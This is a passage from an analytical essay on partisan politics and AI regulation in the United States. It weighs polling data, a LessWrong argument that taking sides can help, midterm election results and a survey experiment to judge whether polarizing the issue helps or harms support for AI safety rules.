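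By October the campaign had not turned most Republicans against regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation, as did 66 percent of Americans overall, up from 60 percent the previous December. Forlini thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks began and cites the Politico poll. But that poll appeared only about a week after Coxon resigned, and one poll can't show a change. Republican support might have been even higher without the campaign. Finding out would have required asking Republicans the same question just before and just after the campaign.

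### Whether taking sides helps

Some supporters of AI rules want to keep the issue out of party politics because they fear that if one party adopts it, the other will oppose it. When Annenberg asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump, AI regulation divided the parties least. Still, 73 percent of Democrats and only 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI. Nearly a quarter of all respondents thought there would have been no difference, more than on any other issue. Annenberg's researchers think either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

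In the short LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that partisanship is less dangerous than these supporters fear. On this view, a party that adopts an already popular policy improves its own image without making the policy look worse. The main examples are tariffs and the federal operation in Minneapolis, on which Trump backed down after fierce partisan criticism because his position was unpopular. garrison adds that many right-wing commentators agreed with Bernie Sanders when he opposed a brand of surveillance camera, even as they insulted him. The post concludes that the best way to change Trump's mind is to make AI a much bigger issue, with help from anyone who has a large audience.

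These examples show that partisan pressure can work, but they were selected to support the post's case, and the post omits climate change, a warning example that one of Tegmark's readers raised. The argument also depends on the policy being popular. Safety standards are popular among both Republicans and Democrats, but a slowdown that might let China pull ahead is not, especially among Trump's voters. A partisan campaign for testing could therefore succeed where one for a slowdown would fail, and campaigners who present the two as a single cause risk losing support for both.

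The midterm elections are weak evidence for taking sides. Two funds targeted 11 candidates for their ties to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. The network that Anthropic supports backed candidates of both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. But Gage warns that most of the funds' 11 targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. People are poor judges of what decided their vote, but the figure suggests that AI was no longer an obscure issue.

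The experiment by Battiston and colleagues gives garrison a little support, since the balanced statement made people less willing to sign a petition and the pessimistic one did not. But no participant read a statement from a real party leader, and such statements are the source of the polarization danger. A better test may come when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If they bring a bill on mandatory testing to a vote and Republican voters still support testing afterwards, garrison will look right. If that support falls sharply, the people who wanted to keep AI out of party politics will have had good reason to worry.
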